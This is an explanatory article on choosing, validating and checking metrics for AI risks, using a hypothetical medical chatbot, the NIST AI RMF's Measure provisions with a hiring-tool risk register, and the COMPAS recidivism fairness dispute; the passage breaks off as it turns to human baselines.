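# Choosing metrics for AI risks: what to measure, what cannot be measured, and how to check the measurements

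## What a risk metric is and what it depends on

People who build, buy or regulate AI systems want to know how much harm a system may do. The answer usually comes from tests, as a number such as the share of a chatbot's replies that contain a dangerous error, or a driverless car's crashes per million miles. A metric is the rule that turns observations of a system into such a number or grade. The arithmetic is usually simple, and most disputes are about what the result means. The US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes measurement guidance, calls the whole activity of assessing an AI system "test, evaluation, verification and validation" (TEVV).

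In a hypothetical example, a company builds a chatbot that answers the public's medical questions. Evaluators hold 1,000 test conversations with it. Physicians check the transcripts against written rules and mark 20 conversations as containing unsafe advice. The company announces a rate of 2%.

### Why 2% is not yet a risk

NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of the agency's framework for managing AI risks, defines risk as a composite of how probable an event is and how large its consequences would be. The EU's AI Act, in the text on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, has the same two parts: the probability of harm and its severity. Neither document prescribes how to combine them. Where every harm fits on one scale, such as deaths or money, analysts commonly multiply and add:

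R = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + …

Here each p is the probability of one kind of harm over some period, and each s is the severity of that harm.

The chatbot's 2% is the frequency of unsafe advice in conversations that evaluators made up, so it is neither a p nor an s. Estimating the probability of harm from it requires several facts that the test did not measure. Suppose the public holds a million conversations a month with the chatbot and asks questions similar to the evaluators'. About 20,000 of those conversations will contain unsafe advice. If one user in ten acts on it, and one in a hundred of those comes to harm, the chatbot harms 20 people a month. If half of the users act on it instead, the chatbot harms 100 people a month, although the test score is still 2%. The score also doesn't measure severity, because an overlooked heart attack and an excessive dose of vitamin C each count as one unsafe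 conversation under the test's rules.

### From an idea to a number to a decision

The vocabulary of measurement comes from psychologists, education researchers and political scientists, who have long had to measure things that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or ideology. A construct is the thing an evaluator wants to know about. A proxy is something observable that the evaluator measures in its place, as when a court's risk score uses re-arrest in place of reoffending. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought these ideas into the study of AI.

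One of their examples comes from US health care, where some providers use models to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex illnesses. The construct is how much a patient would benefit. The models' designers assumed that the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most, and used the future cost of care as a proxy for need. But a patient with poor access to care incurs lower costs than an equally sick patient with good access. When Obermeyer and colleagues examined one such model, only 18% of the patients it selected were Black, and Black and white patients with similar predicted costs were not similarly healthy. The usual check in machine learning, how well a model predicts data it has not seen, would not have revealed the fault, because a model could predict costs perfectly and still select the wrong patients.

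Jacobs and Wallach argue that many of the harms researchers discuss as algorithmic unfairness are mismatches between a construct and its stand-in, and that people overlook these mismatches because they treat the two as the same thing. They also argue that some constructs, especially fairness, have several conflicting meanings. Two evaluators with rival formulas for fairness may be disagreeing about values, which better mathematics will not resolve.

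Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, extended the argument to generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. They distinguish the broad idea, an explicit definition of it, the instruments that measure it and the resulting measurements. They complain that developers of AI tests tend to go straight from the broad idea to the instruments. They do not promise that better measurement will lead to better systems or rules.

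For the chatbot, the construct is the safety of medical advice, which people can define differently. A chatbot that sent everyone with a sore throat to the emergency department would never miss an emergency, but some physicians would still object to it. If the company doesn't define safety, each grader will use their own definition. Wallach and colleagues describe this problem in two widely used tests of stereotyping, whose paid annotators had to decide for themselves whether a true generalisation about a group counts as a stereotype.

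The proxy for what happens to a patient is a physician's verdict on a transcript. The verdict may not match the outcome, because a frightened patient may stop reading at the first reassuring sentence, while the physician reads to the end.

The metric is the share of conversations that contain unsafe advice. Computing it requires an aggregation rule, which combines several measurements into one score. Suppose the 1,000 conversations cover ten topics, with 100 on each, and all 20 failures concern chest pain. The mean failure rate across topics is 2%, and the maximum is 20%. Both figures are correct, but the maximum is more useful to someone with heart disease.

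The last step is to decide what to do about the score. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities for AI safety, describes thresholds, which are values at which a developer has to act, for instance by adding safeguards. The company might decide to release any version that scores below 3%. The test can't justify choosing 3% over 1%, because that choice depends on how much harm the company and its regulators will tolerate. Other people may then use the score for purposes the evaluators didn't consider. For example, a hospital might buy the chatbot for its cancer patients because of its score on a test that included no cancer patients. *What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026), a biochemist's essay on AI safety tests, recommends two questions from her graduate school's journal club: what did the experimenters measure, and which claims does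 that support?

A threshold also gives developers a reason to game the metric, which NIST lists among the pitfalls of measuring AI risks. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. If the company trains its chatbot on the graders' rules until the rate drops to 0.5%, the new figure doesn't show whether the advice became safer or merely fits the rules better.

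### Validity and reliability

Construct validity is the degree to which a metric captures the construct that its users take it to measure. The chatbot's 2% unsafe rate has low construct validity if the graders' rules cover drug doses but omit missed emergencies. Jacobs and Wallach list seven kinds of evidence for construct validity. One is convergent validity, which is agreement with other sound measures of the same construct. Another is discriminant validity, which a metric lacks if it tracks a different construct. For example, if the chatbot's unsafe rate fell whenever its answers grew longer, the physicians might be grading thoroughness instead of safety.

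External validity is the degree to which a test result holds in other settings, especially real use. The 2% has external validity if real patients, who may misremember symptoms and misspell drug names, also receive unsafe advice in about 2% of conversations. Chatbots get nearly perfect scores on medical licensing exams, but people may still do badly when they use them for medical help. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 1,298 people to work through ten medical scenarios with help from one of three chatbots or in a control group. The people with chatbots did worse than those who relied on online searches or their own judgment. The models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, are now old, so the trial is weak evidence about how well current chatbots would do. It is better evidence that licensing exam scores can fail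 to predict how well chatbots help people, because the exams leave out the user.

Predictive validity is the degree to which a metric forecasts a later outcome. The chatbot's test has predictive validity if versions with higher unsafe rates later cause more hospital admissions. This differs from external validity, because a test might put the unsafe rate at 2% when the rate in real use is 6% and still rank ten versions of the chatbot in the right order. In the trial by Bean and colleagues, neither benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions with a scoring rule) nor simulated conversations predicted the problems that arose with real users, according to Nature Asia (2026), the publisher's news service. The researchers read 30 of the real conversations closely and found that participants often gave the chatbot incomplete or wrong information.

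Reliability is the degree to which repeating a measurement gives the same result. The chatbot's test is reliable if evaluators rerun it next week on the same version and again get close to 2%. Jacobs and Wallach cite a New York teacher with 26 years' experience who received 6 points out of 100 from a statistical model of teacher effectiveness one year and 96 the next. Some variation is due to chance. With 20 failures in 1,000 conversations, the underlying failure rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 1.3% and 3.1%. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) describes a further difficulty specific to AI systems, which may change between two tests in ways that evaluators cannot see. Evaluators then cannot tell whether the test is unreliable or the system has changed. High reliability does not guarantee validity either, since a grader who passes every answer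 will report a 0% failure rate every time.

### Baselines

A baseline is the comparison that gives a score meaning, such as human performance, a simpler system, an earlier version or no AI at all. For the chatbot, one possible baseline is a nurse on a telephone line. In *Safety, efficiency and health-related quality of telephone triage*, Graversen, Christensen and colleagues (2020) had 24 physicians assess recordings of 1,294 real calls to two Danish out-of-hours services. Nurses under-triaged 3.7% of their calls, meaning they directed the caller to less urgent care than the case required. General practitioners under-triaged 7.3% of theirs, and other physicians 6.1%.

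The chatbot's 2% and the nurses' 3.7% count different things, so the company can't conclude from them that its chatbot does better than the nurses. The Danish assessors looked for clinically relevant errors of urgency, while the company's graders looked for breaches of a list of rules. The nurses also sent 9.1% of callers to more urgent care than they needed, an error that the chatbot's metric may not count. The nurses' figure also depends on who assessed the calls. Graversen and colleagues noticed that assessors favoured their own profession, and had to adjust for it.

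Other studies give different figures for nurses. *Triage Errors in Primary and Pre–Primary Care* cites one in which nurses underestimated the urgency of 19% of patients, and a review in which telephone triage was safe for 97% of all callers but only 46% of those in high-risk groups. Much of that difference is due to the base rate, which is how often an outcome occurs in a population before anyone applies a test or prediction. Emergencies are rare among ordinary callers, so a service can handle them badly and still look safe overall. If ten of the chatbot's 1,000 test conversations describe emergencies, failing all ten would raise its unsafe rate by only one percentage point. A fair comparison would therefore give the nurses and the chatbot the same cases and the same graders. NIST warns that human baselines are still hard to standardise, because AI systems carry out tasks differently from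 people.

A search engine is another possible baseline, but it is harder to test against because the evaluators have to compare what people do after using each tool. The chatbots in the trial by Bean and colleagues fell short by that standard. Last year's version of the chatbot is the easiest comparison, because the company can rerun the same questions. If the old version scored 4%, the new one has halved the rate, though both may still be worse than a nurse. Figures from unrelated tests make poor baselines. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), physicians judged 5% to 13% of the answers from four public chatbots unsafe, but the study used different questions and rules, so the company cannot compare its 2% with those figures.

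### Sensitivity analysis

A sensitivity analysis checks how much a result changes when the assumptions, inputs or choices behind it change. For the chatbot, an obvious choice to vary is the grader. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026), a second radiologist applied the first's written rules to 865 answer options, and the two agreed on 79.4% of the "unsafe" labels. Three psychiatrists agreed far less in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), where they used a shared scoring guide to rate 360 chatbot responses on mental health. Their agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.40 is the customary minimum. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm.

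It is less clear how much a change of graders would move the average. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzes a large set of chatbot answers on health that physicians had graded. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases, but differences between individual physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. If the company's graders are similar, a new panel might again report about 2% but object to different conversations. The psychiatrists, by contrast, differed from one another consistently, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. The company can check which pattern applies by having a second panel grade the same transcripts. If that panel marks 45 conversations as unsafe, the company should report both 2% and 4.5%.

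If software replaces the physicians, the base rate matters again. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 conversations are unsafe, and an automated grader catches 95% of unsafe conversations and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. It will flag 19 of the 20 unsafe conversations and 49 of the 980 safe ones. The measured rate is then 6.8%, more than three times the true rate of 2%, and most of the flagged conversations are safe.

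A risk metric also depends on the mix of questions. In *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation*, Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues (2026) sorted 18,707 consumer questions from six public health benchmarks and found that 5.5% were about managing chronic disease, which is the main reason for 39% of visits to US doctors' offices. Suppose the invented chatbot gives unsafe advice in 6% of conversations about chronic disease and in 1.8% of all others. Its overall rate is 2% with the benchmarks' share of chronic disease questions and 3.4% with the share in office visits. Office visits are an imperfect guide to what people ask a chatbot, and Rajkomar and colleagues did not show that chatbots do worse on the neglected topics. They argue that the benchmarks contain too few such questions to tell.

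The required form of an answer can change a measured result. An earlier study had reported that ChatGPT Health, a consumer chatbot, under-triaged 51.6% of emergencies. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the four emergency cases behind that figure to six other models. With the original exam-style prompt, which required the models to answer with one of four letters, they under-triaged 17% of the time. When the researchers reworded the cases as a patient might and let the models reply in prose, the rate was 50%. With the same rewording and a forced letter, it was 21%. The effect was reversed in a separate asthma case, where Gemini 3.1 Pro chose emergency care in none of 25 runs when it had to pick a letter and recommended it in all 25 when it could write freely.

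Four is a very small number of cases to base a percentage on, and Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health itself. But they were able to find the source of the 50%. Every prose answer that counted as a failure had told the patient to see a doctor the same day, and the graders, which were also language models, had classified that advice as "within 24–48 hours" instead of "emergency department now". Whether same-day advice is unsafe in those four cases depends on how the evaluators define safety.

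## NIST's rules for choosing metrics and recording what is not measured

The evaluators of the medical chatbot had to decide what to count, who should grade it and what to compare the result with. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) sets out a general procedure for making and recording such decisions. Congress called for the framework in a 2020 law. According to NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023), the framework is voluntary and intended for organisations of any size in any industry.

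The core of the framework is four groups of activities, which NIST calls functions. Govern covers assigning responsibilities and setting policies within an organisation. Map covers working out how people will use an AI system and what could go wrong. Measure covers testing, and Manage covers the response to the risks. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides each function into numbered provisions, such as Measure 1.1. A companion Playbook suggests actions for each provision, and NIST's *Measure* is the Playbook's chapter on testing. NIST released the framework on 26 January 2023 and the first complete Playbook on 30 March, according to its project timeline (NIST, 2021).

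The provisions are not a checklist, and NIST doesn't require organisations to follow them in order. In practice, some must still come before others, because an organisation can't check a metric until it has chosen it.

### Choosing metrics and recording the gaps

Suppose a retail chain plans to buy software that scores job applications and interview only the applicants with high scores. Under Map 5.1, the chain first lists the software's possible effects and estimates how likely and how large each one is. It can draw on incident reports, past uses of similar systems and feedback from outsiders.

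Under Measure 1.1, the chain then chooses metrics, starting with the most significant risks, and documents any risk that it will not or cannot measure. In the Playbook, NIST suggests recording the criteria for selecting metrics, the metrics considered but not used, and a justification for each risk left unmeasured. A later reader can use the list of unused metrics to check whether the chain simply picked the metrics on which the tool did best. In its Generative AI Profile, a 2024 supplement for systems that produce text, images and other content, NIST similarly says that organisations should track the risks they cannot measure quantitatively and explain why they can't, for example because of technical limits or a lack of resources.

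The chain's main construct is hireability. NIST lists hireability, fairness and honesty as examples of constructs that evaluators may be unable to observe or measure directly. Under Measure 2.5, an organisation that uses a proxy for such a construct should show that the proxy captures the construct and document the assumptions behind the proxy. The chain's proxy is the judgment of three senior recruiters, who read 500 old applications without seeing the tool's scores. For 200 of the applicants, at least two recruiters would offer an interview.

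Companies often keep such information in a risk register, which is a list of risks with an assessment of each one and a planned response. Witte (2026), in *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk*, a draft that NIST published in October, describes how the registers of separate departments can feed into a risk profile for a whole enterprise. The chain's register for the hiring tool might look like this, with invented figures:

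| Risk | Metric and result | Company's limit | Metric considered but not used |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool rejects applicants who deserve an interview | Share of the senior recruiters' 200 choices that the tool rejects: 15% | 20% | Later job performance. It takes a year to collect and leaves out everyone the tool rejected. |
| The tool disadvantages applicants over 50 | Difference in the share of applicants selected, in 4,000 applications: 46% of younger and 38% of older applicants, a gap of 8 percentage points | 5 points | Difference in the share of deserving applicants rejected. Only 50 of the 200 are over 50, so each one moves their rate by two points. |
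| Applicants raise their scores by copying phrases from the job advertisement | Share of 200 rejected applications that the tool accepts after testers paste in such phrases: 16% | 10% | Recruiters' complaints about copied text. Recruiters may not notice it. |
| People with disabilities don't apply because software will judge them | Not measured | None | Number of applicants who disclose a disability. See the justification. |

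The tool exceeds the company's limits on age and on copied phrases, so the chain has to fix those problems, accept them or abandon the purchase. The unmeasured risk needs a written justification, which might read:

> The company cannot measure how many people with disabilities the tool deters, because it has no record of people who read the advertisement and did not apply. A survey of applicants would miss the same people. The company considered counting applicants who disclose a disability, but many do not disclose one, and the count changes with the local job market. The lack of a figure does not mean that the risk is low. The head of recruitment will track the risk through interviews with disabled jobseekers, offer a way to apply by telephone without the tool, and review this decision in six months, or sooner if the interviews show that the tool is deterring people.

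The sentence about low risk reflects the NIST framework's warning that being unable to measure a risk does not imply that the risk is high or low. The entry is also useful because the chain's age metric has the same gap. It covers only people who applied, so it would not change if older workers stopped applying. NIST similarly notes that fairness metrics can look balanced across demographic groups even when people with disabilities cannot use the system.

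### Checking the metrics

Measure 1.2 covers whether the metrics still suit the system and its setting. The Playbook suggests assessing the external validity of every measurement and developing new metrics where the existing ones are insufficient. The chain's 500 applications were for jobs in shops. If the chain starts using the tool to hire accountants, the 15% figure may no longer hold, and the senior recruiters may be the wrong people to judge.

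Conditions around a system can also change while the system stays the same. In a comment on a draft of the framework, *Call for Comments AI Risk Management Framework* (2022), the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a US civil rights group, describes how the COVID-19 pandemic changed data on commuting, purchases and job retention so much that many predictive models became invalid. It adds that the resulting errors could affect some groups more than others.

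Measure 2.13 covers the quality of the metrics and the testing process. NIST suggests asking whether a metric helps an organisation find and remove errors, whether users and affected communities accept it, and whether a plain description would work better than an overly complex method. The hiring tool's 15%, for instance, doesn't show why the tool rejected 30 deserving applicants. A recruiter who reads the 30 applications may find that half mention a career break, and the vendor can fix how the tool treats those breaks.

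NIST also warns that a metric may reflect factors unrelated to its purpose. If the senior recruiters like applicants who have worked for a rival chain, a tool with the same preference will look accurate. The age metric has a different weakness. The vendor could close the gap by selecting some older applicants at random, which would do little for deserving older applicants.

Testers may also have reasons not to find problems. Measure 1.3 calls for regular assessments to involve outside assessors or internal experts who did not help build the system. The Playbook also suggests examining the testers' incentives to identify risks. A chain that relied on the vendor's test results would have good reason to do this.

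### Baselines, risks without metrics, and updates

Under Measure 3.1, NIST suggests comparing an AI system's risks with those of simpler or traditional models, with human performance and with other manual benchmarks. The chain can do this with its 500 old applications. It has the tool, a short checklist of job requirements and its ordinary recruiters each select 220 applicants. The number has to be the same for all three, since anyone can reject fewer deserving applicants by interviewing more people. Suppose the results are as follows:

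| Method | Deserving applicants rejected, out of 200 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary recruiters | 24 | 12% |
| Hiring tool | 30 | 15% |
| Checklist | 36 | 18% |

The tool is within the company's limit of 20%, but it does worse than the recruiters whose work it would replace. It beats a checklist by six applicants, which may be due to chance. The chain might still buy the tool to save time, but it can no longer say that the tool selects applicants better than its recruiters do.

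Measure 3.2 covers risks that are hard to assess with current techniques or have no metric yet. The Playbook's suggestions include recourse mechanisms, which let people challenge a faulty output, and bug bounties, which reward outsiders for finding faults. Its references include Twitter's 2021 bounty challenge on algorithmic bias. Research with users and affected communities is another option.

A bounty might reveal that the hiring tool marks down applicants with long absences for illness, but it can't show how many jobseekers the tool deters from applying. Appeals can't show this either, because people who never applied have no decision to appeal. Interviews with disabled jobseekers are the best of these methods for this unmeasured risk. They can show that the tool deters some people and why, although a few dozen interviews won't give a reliable estimate of how many.

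The Playbook suggests that organisations determine and document "the rate of occurrence and severity level" of difficult-to-measure risks when they make certain decisions, including whether to proceed with a system, but NIST does not explain how to determine a rate for a risk that has no metric. The chain could record a wide range, such as between zero and 300 people a year, and its reasons, because a single figure would look more precise than the evidence allows.

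Complaints are also hard to interpret as a measure of risk. If only three applicants appeal in a year, the tool may be working well, or few applicants may know they can appeal. Measure 3.3 concerns appeals and reports from users, and the Playbook suggests measuring how many people know about the feedback process as well as how many use it.

Measure 4.3 deals with improvements and declines in performance. NIST suggests setting quantitative baselines, then running a sensitivity analysis "to characterize actual and expected variance in performance" after updates to the system or to procedures. Suppose the vendor predicts that a new version will reject 12% of deserving applicants instead of 15%. The chain reruns its tests and gets 11%, but the age gap grows from 8 points to 10. The chain records the expected and actual changes, and what they mean for the risks in its register.

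This is a narrow use of the term. A sensitivity analysis in the usual sense also varies the assumptions behind a result while the system stays the same. For the chain, the obvious assumption to vary is how many of the three senior recruiters must favour an applicant:

| Senior recruiters who must favour the applicant | Deserving applicants | Rejected by the tool | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 120 | 9 | 7.5% |
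| At least two | 200 | 30 | 15% |
| At least one | 290 | 87 | 30% |

The tool and the applications are the same in every row, but the tool exceeds the company's 20% limit if one recruiter's vote is enough. The rates for the checklist and the ordinary recruiters would change too, so the chain would have to recalculate the whole comparison. Measure 4.3 doesn't call for this. The Playbook's fairness suggestions under Measure 2.11 also mention sensitivity analysis, but don't specify what to vary. If the chain follows Measure 2.5, it will at least have written down its two-out-of-three rule, so an outsider can see and test the assumption.

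### What the framework leaves open

The framework is voluntary, and NIST expects some users to apply all of its provisions and others to choose among them. The retail chain could leave out the tracking of unmeasured risks and still truthfully say that it uses the AI RMF. The ACLU wanted NIST to address the incentives of profit-seeking organisations. Those incentives matter here because the provisions that are easiest to skip are often those that would produce bad news.

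NIST also gives no rule for ranking risks, although Measure 1.1 tells organisations to start with the most significant ones. Manage 1.2 lists impact, likelihood and "available resources or methods" as grounds for deciding which risks to treat first, but gives them no weights. Suppose the chain rates likelihood and severity from 1 to 5 and multiplies them. Rejecting deserving applicants scores 5 × 2 = 10, the disadvantage to older applicants scores 3 × 4 = 12, and copied phrases score 4 × 2 = 8. The disadvantage to older applicants therefore ranks first, but the rejection of deserving applicants would rank first if the chain used likelihood alone.

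If the risk of deterring people with disabilities has a severity of 4 and an unknown likelihood, its score lies between 4 and 20, so it could be the least or the most important of the four risks. NIST suggests that a system may need higher initial priority if it affects people directly or if its developers trained it on personal data. That advice helps a company decide whether to prioritize the hiring tool over, say, software that monitors its freezers, but it doesn't help the company rank four risks of the same tool.

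The framework also sets no standard for how good a metric must be, such as a minimum sample size, level of agreement between graders or degree of construct validity. The chain's 20% limit is lenient, and a stricter company might require the tool to match its recruiters' 12%. The same tool would pass at one company and fail at the other, even though both followed the framework. NIST has worked on narrower measurement problems elsewhere, in its pilot index of chatbot reliability and its statistical guidance on benchmarks.

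The ACLU raised the more basic question of whether organisations should build or deploy some AI systems at all, and asked for more substantial guidance on that decision, including on non-AI alternatives. The final framework covers this briefly. Organisations make an initial decision about whether to proceed after the Map stage, and under Manage 2.1 they take "viable non-AI alternative systems, approaches, or methods" into account. NIST does not say there how to compare the alternatives or what to do if one does better. The chain could therefore still buy the tool after recording that its own recruiters rejected fewer deserving applicants than the tool did.

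NIST responds to most of these objections by saying that the answers depend on context. The framework lets organisations, regulators and industries decide how much risk is acceptable, because that varies with the application. A 15% rate of missed cases may be tolerable in a tool that screens job applications but unacceptable in one that screens for cancer. In a July 2025 outline for a proposed international standard on testing AI, NIST also said it did not plan to recommend specific methods in detail because AI and the methods for testing it were changing so fast.

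This is a good argument against universal thresholds, but a weaker one against rules about procedure. NIST could ask every organisation to explain how it ranked its risks and to show how much each result changes under other reasonable assumptions, without itself setting an acceptable level of risk. Such rules would suit a hospital as well as a retailer. They would also cost more to follow, which matters because the framework is voluntary and meant to be usable by small organisations.

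Evidence about whether the framework works would help settle the argument, but NIST's *Effectiveness of the AI RMF* (2023) leaves that evaluation, and the development of metrics for it, to future work. Meanwhile, NIST encourages organisations to check whether the framework has improved how they handle risk.

### The revision and the TEVV-Athlon draft

NIST is revising the framework, but had not released a new version by late 2026. NIST notes on its website that the White House, in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, told the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. That instruction could affect provisions such as Measure 2.12 on environmental impact or Govern 3 on workforce diversity, but it doesn't concern the rules for choosing metrics or documenting unmeasured risks. NIST plans to update the Playbook after revising the framework.

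A separate NIST draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), announced on 7 August, covers testing in more detail. It sets out a four-stage method for designing an assessment around an organisation's own objectives. In the resulting assessment, called a TEVV-Athlon, evaluators put an AI system through a set of "Events" and "Tools". These produce data on "Blocks", which relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure. The draft includes a worked example and is meant to cover many kinds of AI, from statistical models to agents.

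*NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* (Marks, 2026) lists the stages as "articulate and organize", "define and construct", "apply and measure" and "synthesize and interrogate". The retail chain would first state what it needs to know, such as whether the tool finds good shop staff without shutting out older applicants. It would then define "good", design the tests, run them and work out which conclusions the results support. Measure 1.1 begins later, with a list of risks that need metrics. The TEVV-Athlon draft therefore gives more attention than Measure 1.1 to the step between a broad idea and a test. Wallach and colleagues complain that developers tend to skip this step.

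According to Marks, a consultant on technology risk, NIST also warns about Goodhart's law in the draft and recommends using several complementary methods, including real-world tests. The draft does not include a standard list of tests that every system must pass. Marks considers this flexibility part of the draft's value but worries that companies will turn the draft into a checklist anyway. He would rely on an evaluation only after learning what its designers wanted to find out, why they chose their measurements, which assumptions affected the results and what they did not test.

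NIST accepted comments on the draft until 6 October 2026. Among other things, it asked for views on how to define testing, evaluation, verification and validation, so even these basic definitions may still change.

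## A recidivism score that one metric calls fair and another unfair

The retail chain had two ways to measure whether its hiring tool disadvantages older applicants, and it could have used either under NIST's framework. In the dispute over COMPAS, a risk score used in US courts, whether the tool looked racially biased depended on the metric.

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) estimates the risk of recidivism, or committing another offence, on a scale from 1 to 10. Northpointe, since renamed equivant, released it in 1998. Depending on the jurisdiction, officials may consult the score when deciding on bail, sentences or parole.

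### Two metrics for the same defendants

In 2016 the US investigative news organisation ProPublica tested the score on defendants in Broward County, Florida, and described its method in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. Its reporters obtained the 2013 and 2014 scores of 18,610 people. They kept the 11,757 who were scored before trial, because the county uses COMPAS mainly to decide whom to release at that stage. They then searched public records for each person and counted any new arrest within two years as recidivism, leaving out traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date.

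Northpointe labels scores of 1 to 4 as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. The reporters combined medium and high into one higher-risk group, since Northpointe's own guide says that both attract more interest from supervision agencies. They had the full two years of records for 7,214 people, including 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants:

| Score and outcome | Black defendants | White defendants |
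|---|---|---|
| Low score, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |
| Higher score, no new arrest (false positive) | 805 | 349 |
| Low score, new arrest (false negative) | 532 | 461 |
| Higher score, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |

ProPublica grouped defendants by whether they were arrested again. Among those with no new arrest, 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants had a higher-risk score (the false positive rate, or FPR). Among those with a new arrest, 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants had a low score (the false negative rate, or FNR). Both differences made Black defendants look more dangerous relative to white defendants.

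The developer, equivant, grouped people by score instead. Its *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally rejects" the conclusion that COMPAS is racially biased, arguing that a given risk label meant roughly the same thing for both groups. Among defendants with higher-risk scores, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants were arrested again. This share is the positive predictive value (PPV), and a tool has predictive parity if its PPV is the same for each group. Calibration is a related criterion that applies to every score separately. Black and white defendants who score 7, for example, should be rearrested at the same rate. Without calibration, a judge would have to know a defendant's race to interpret the score.

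Some critics objected that ProPublica had set the cut-off for "higher risk" too low, but a stricter cut-off made the relative gap between Black and white defendants larger. When the reporters counted only high scores, Black defendants with no new arrest were three times as likely as white defendants with no new arrest to have a high score.

The score does not meet the developer's preferred standard when women are compared with men. ProPublica estimated that 47.5% of women with high scores reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men. A high score therefore overstated women's risk relative to men's. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, but Broward County did not use it.

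### Why the metrics conflict

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed with a little algebra that ProPublica's finding follows from the developer's whenever the two groups have different base rates.

Take a group of N defendants and let p be its base rate, here the share with a new arrest. The tool misses a fraction FNR of those people, so it correctly flags pN(1 − FNR) of them. By the definition of PPV, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives for every correct flag. Multiplying the two gives the number of false positives. Dividing that by (1 − p)N, the number of people with no new arrest, gives the false positive rate:

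FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

For Black defendants in Broward County, p is 0.514, PPV is 0.630 and FNR is 0.280. For white defendants, the values are 0.394, 0.591 and 0.477. The formula then gives:

- Black defendants: 1.059 × 0.588 × 0.720 = 0.448
- White defendants: 0.649 × 0.691 × 0.523 = 0.235

The first factor depends on the defendants and the arrest records, so the developer cannot control it. It is 1.63 times as large for Black defendants as for white defendants. If equivant built a new version with the white defendants' PPV and FNR for both groups, the second and third factors would be equal, but the false positive rate would still be 38% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants. Deleting race from the inputs would not help, and COMPAS already leaves it out.

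The company could equalise the false positive rates by making the tool miss more Black defendants who reoffend. Chouldechova calculates that, with PPV held at 59%, the false negative rate for Black defendants would have to rise from 28% to about 70%. This would make the tool much less accurate and reverse the gap in false negative rates.

The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal, because the first factor is then the same for both groups, and equal PPVs and equal false negative rates guarantee equal false positive rates. It also disappears if the tool produces no false positives, as with perfect prediction, because PPV is then 1 and the middle factor is zero for both groups. COMPAS is far from either condition. It was right about 65% of the time in the Broward data.

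### Arrests as a proxy for offences

The base rate is also the least trustworthy number in the formula. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica should have excluded everyone who entered its two-year data too late for a full two years of follow-up. It excluded those with no new arrest but kept some who had new arrests. This mistake inflates both the base rate and PPV. The two error rates barely change, because each one uses only people with the same outcome.

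A more serious problem is that the data record arrests, while the score is meant to predict reoffending. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015. Some people in the table's "no new arrest" rows probably did reoffend, and some people with a new arrest may have been innocent. If police are more likely to catch offenders from one group, that difference affects every metric in the dispute.

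Two invented neighbourhoods each have 1,000 released defendants, of whom 500 reoffend. Police patrol the first heavily and arrest 400 of its reoffenders, but they arrest only 300 in the second. A tool that predicted reoffending perfectly would flag the 500 reoffenders in each place. Measured against arrests, however, its PPV would be 80% in the first neighbourhood and 60% in the second, and its false positive rates would be 17% and 29%, so it would fail both sides' tests of fairness. A tool trained on the arrest records would learn to rate people in the heavily policed neighbourhood as riskier, which would make it look more accurate.

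Nobody knows how much of the gap between Broward's base rates, 51% and 39%, is due to policing. Policing would explain the whole gap only if police were about 1.3 times as likely to arrest a Black defendant who reoffends as a white defendant who does, ignoring wrongful arrests. That is plausible for some offences. Black people in the US are almost four times as likely as white people to be arrested for drug offences, according to Dressel and Farid's 2018 study, as quoted in *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid* by Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues.

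Police probably have less discretion over violent crime, which makes arrests for it a somewhat better proxy for offending. ProPublica ran the same analysis on COMPAS's separate violence score and found a similar pattern, with false positive rates of 38% for Black defendants and 18% for white ones. The disparity doesn't depend on drug arrests. But the violence score was a poor predictor for everyone, since only 20% of the people it rated as higher risk were later arrested for a violent crime.

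### Whether COMPAS beat simpler predictions

People arguing about whether COMPAS was fair assumed that it predicted well enough to be worth using. Julia Dressel, then an undergraduate at Dartmouth College, and Hany Farid, a computer scientist there, could find no research showing that such tools predicted better than people. Dressel asked, "What's the baseline for human prediction?" in Popular Science's *Courts use algorithms to help determine sentencing*.

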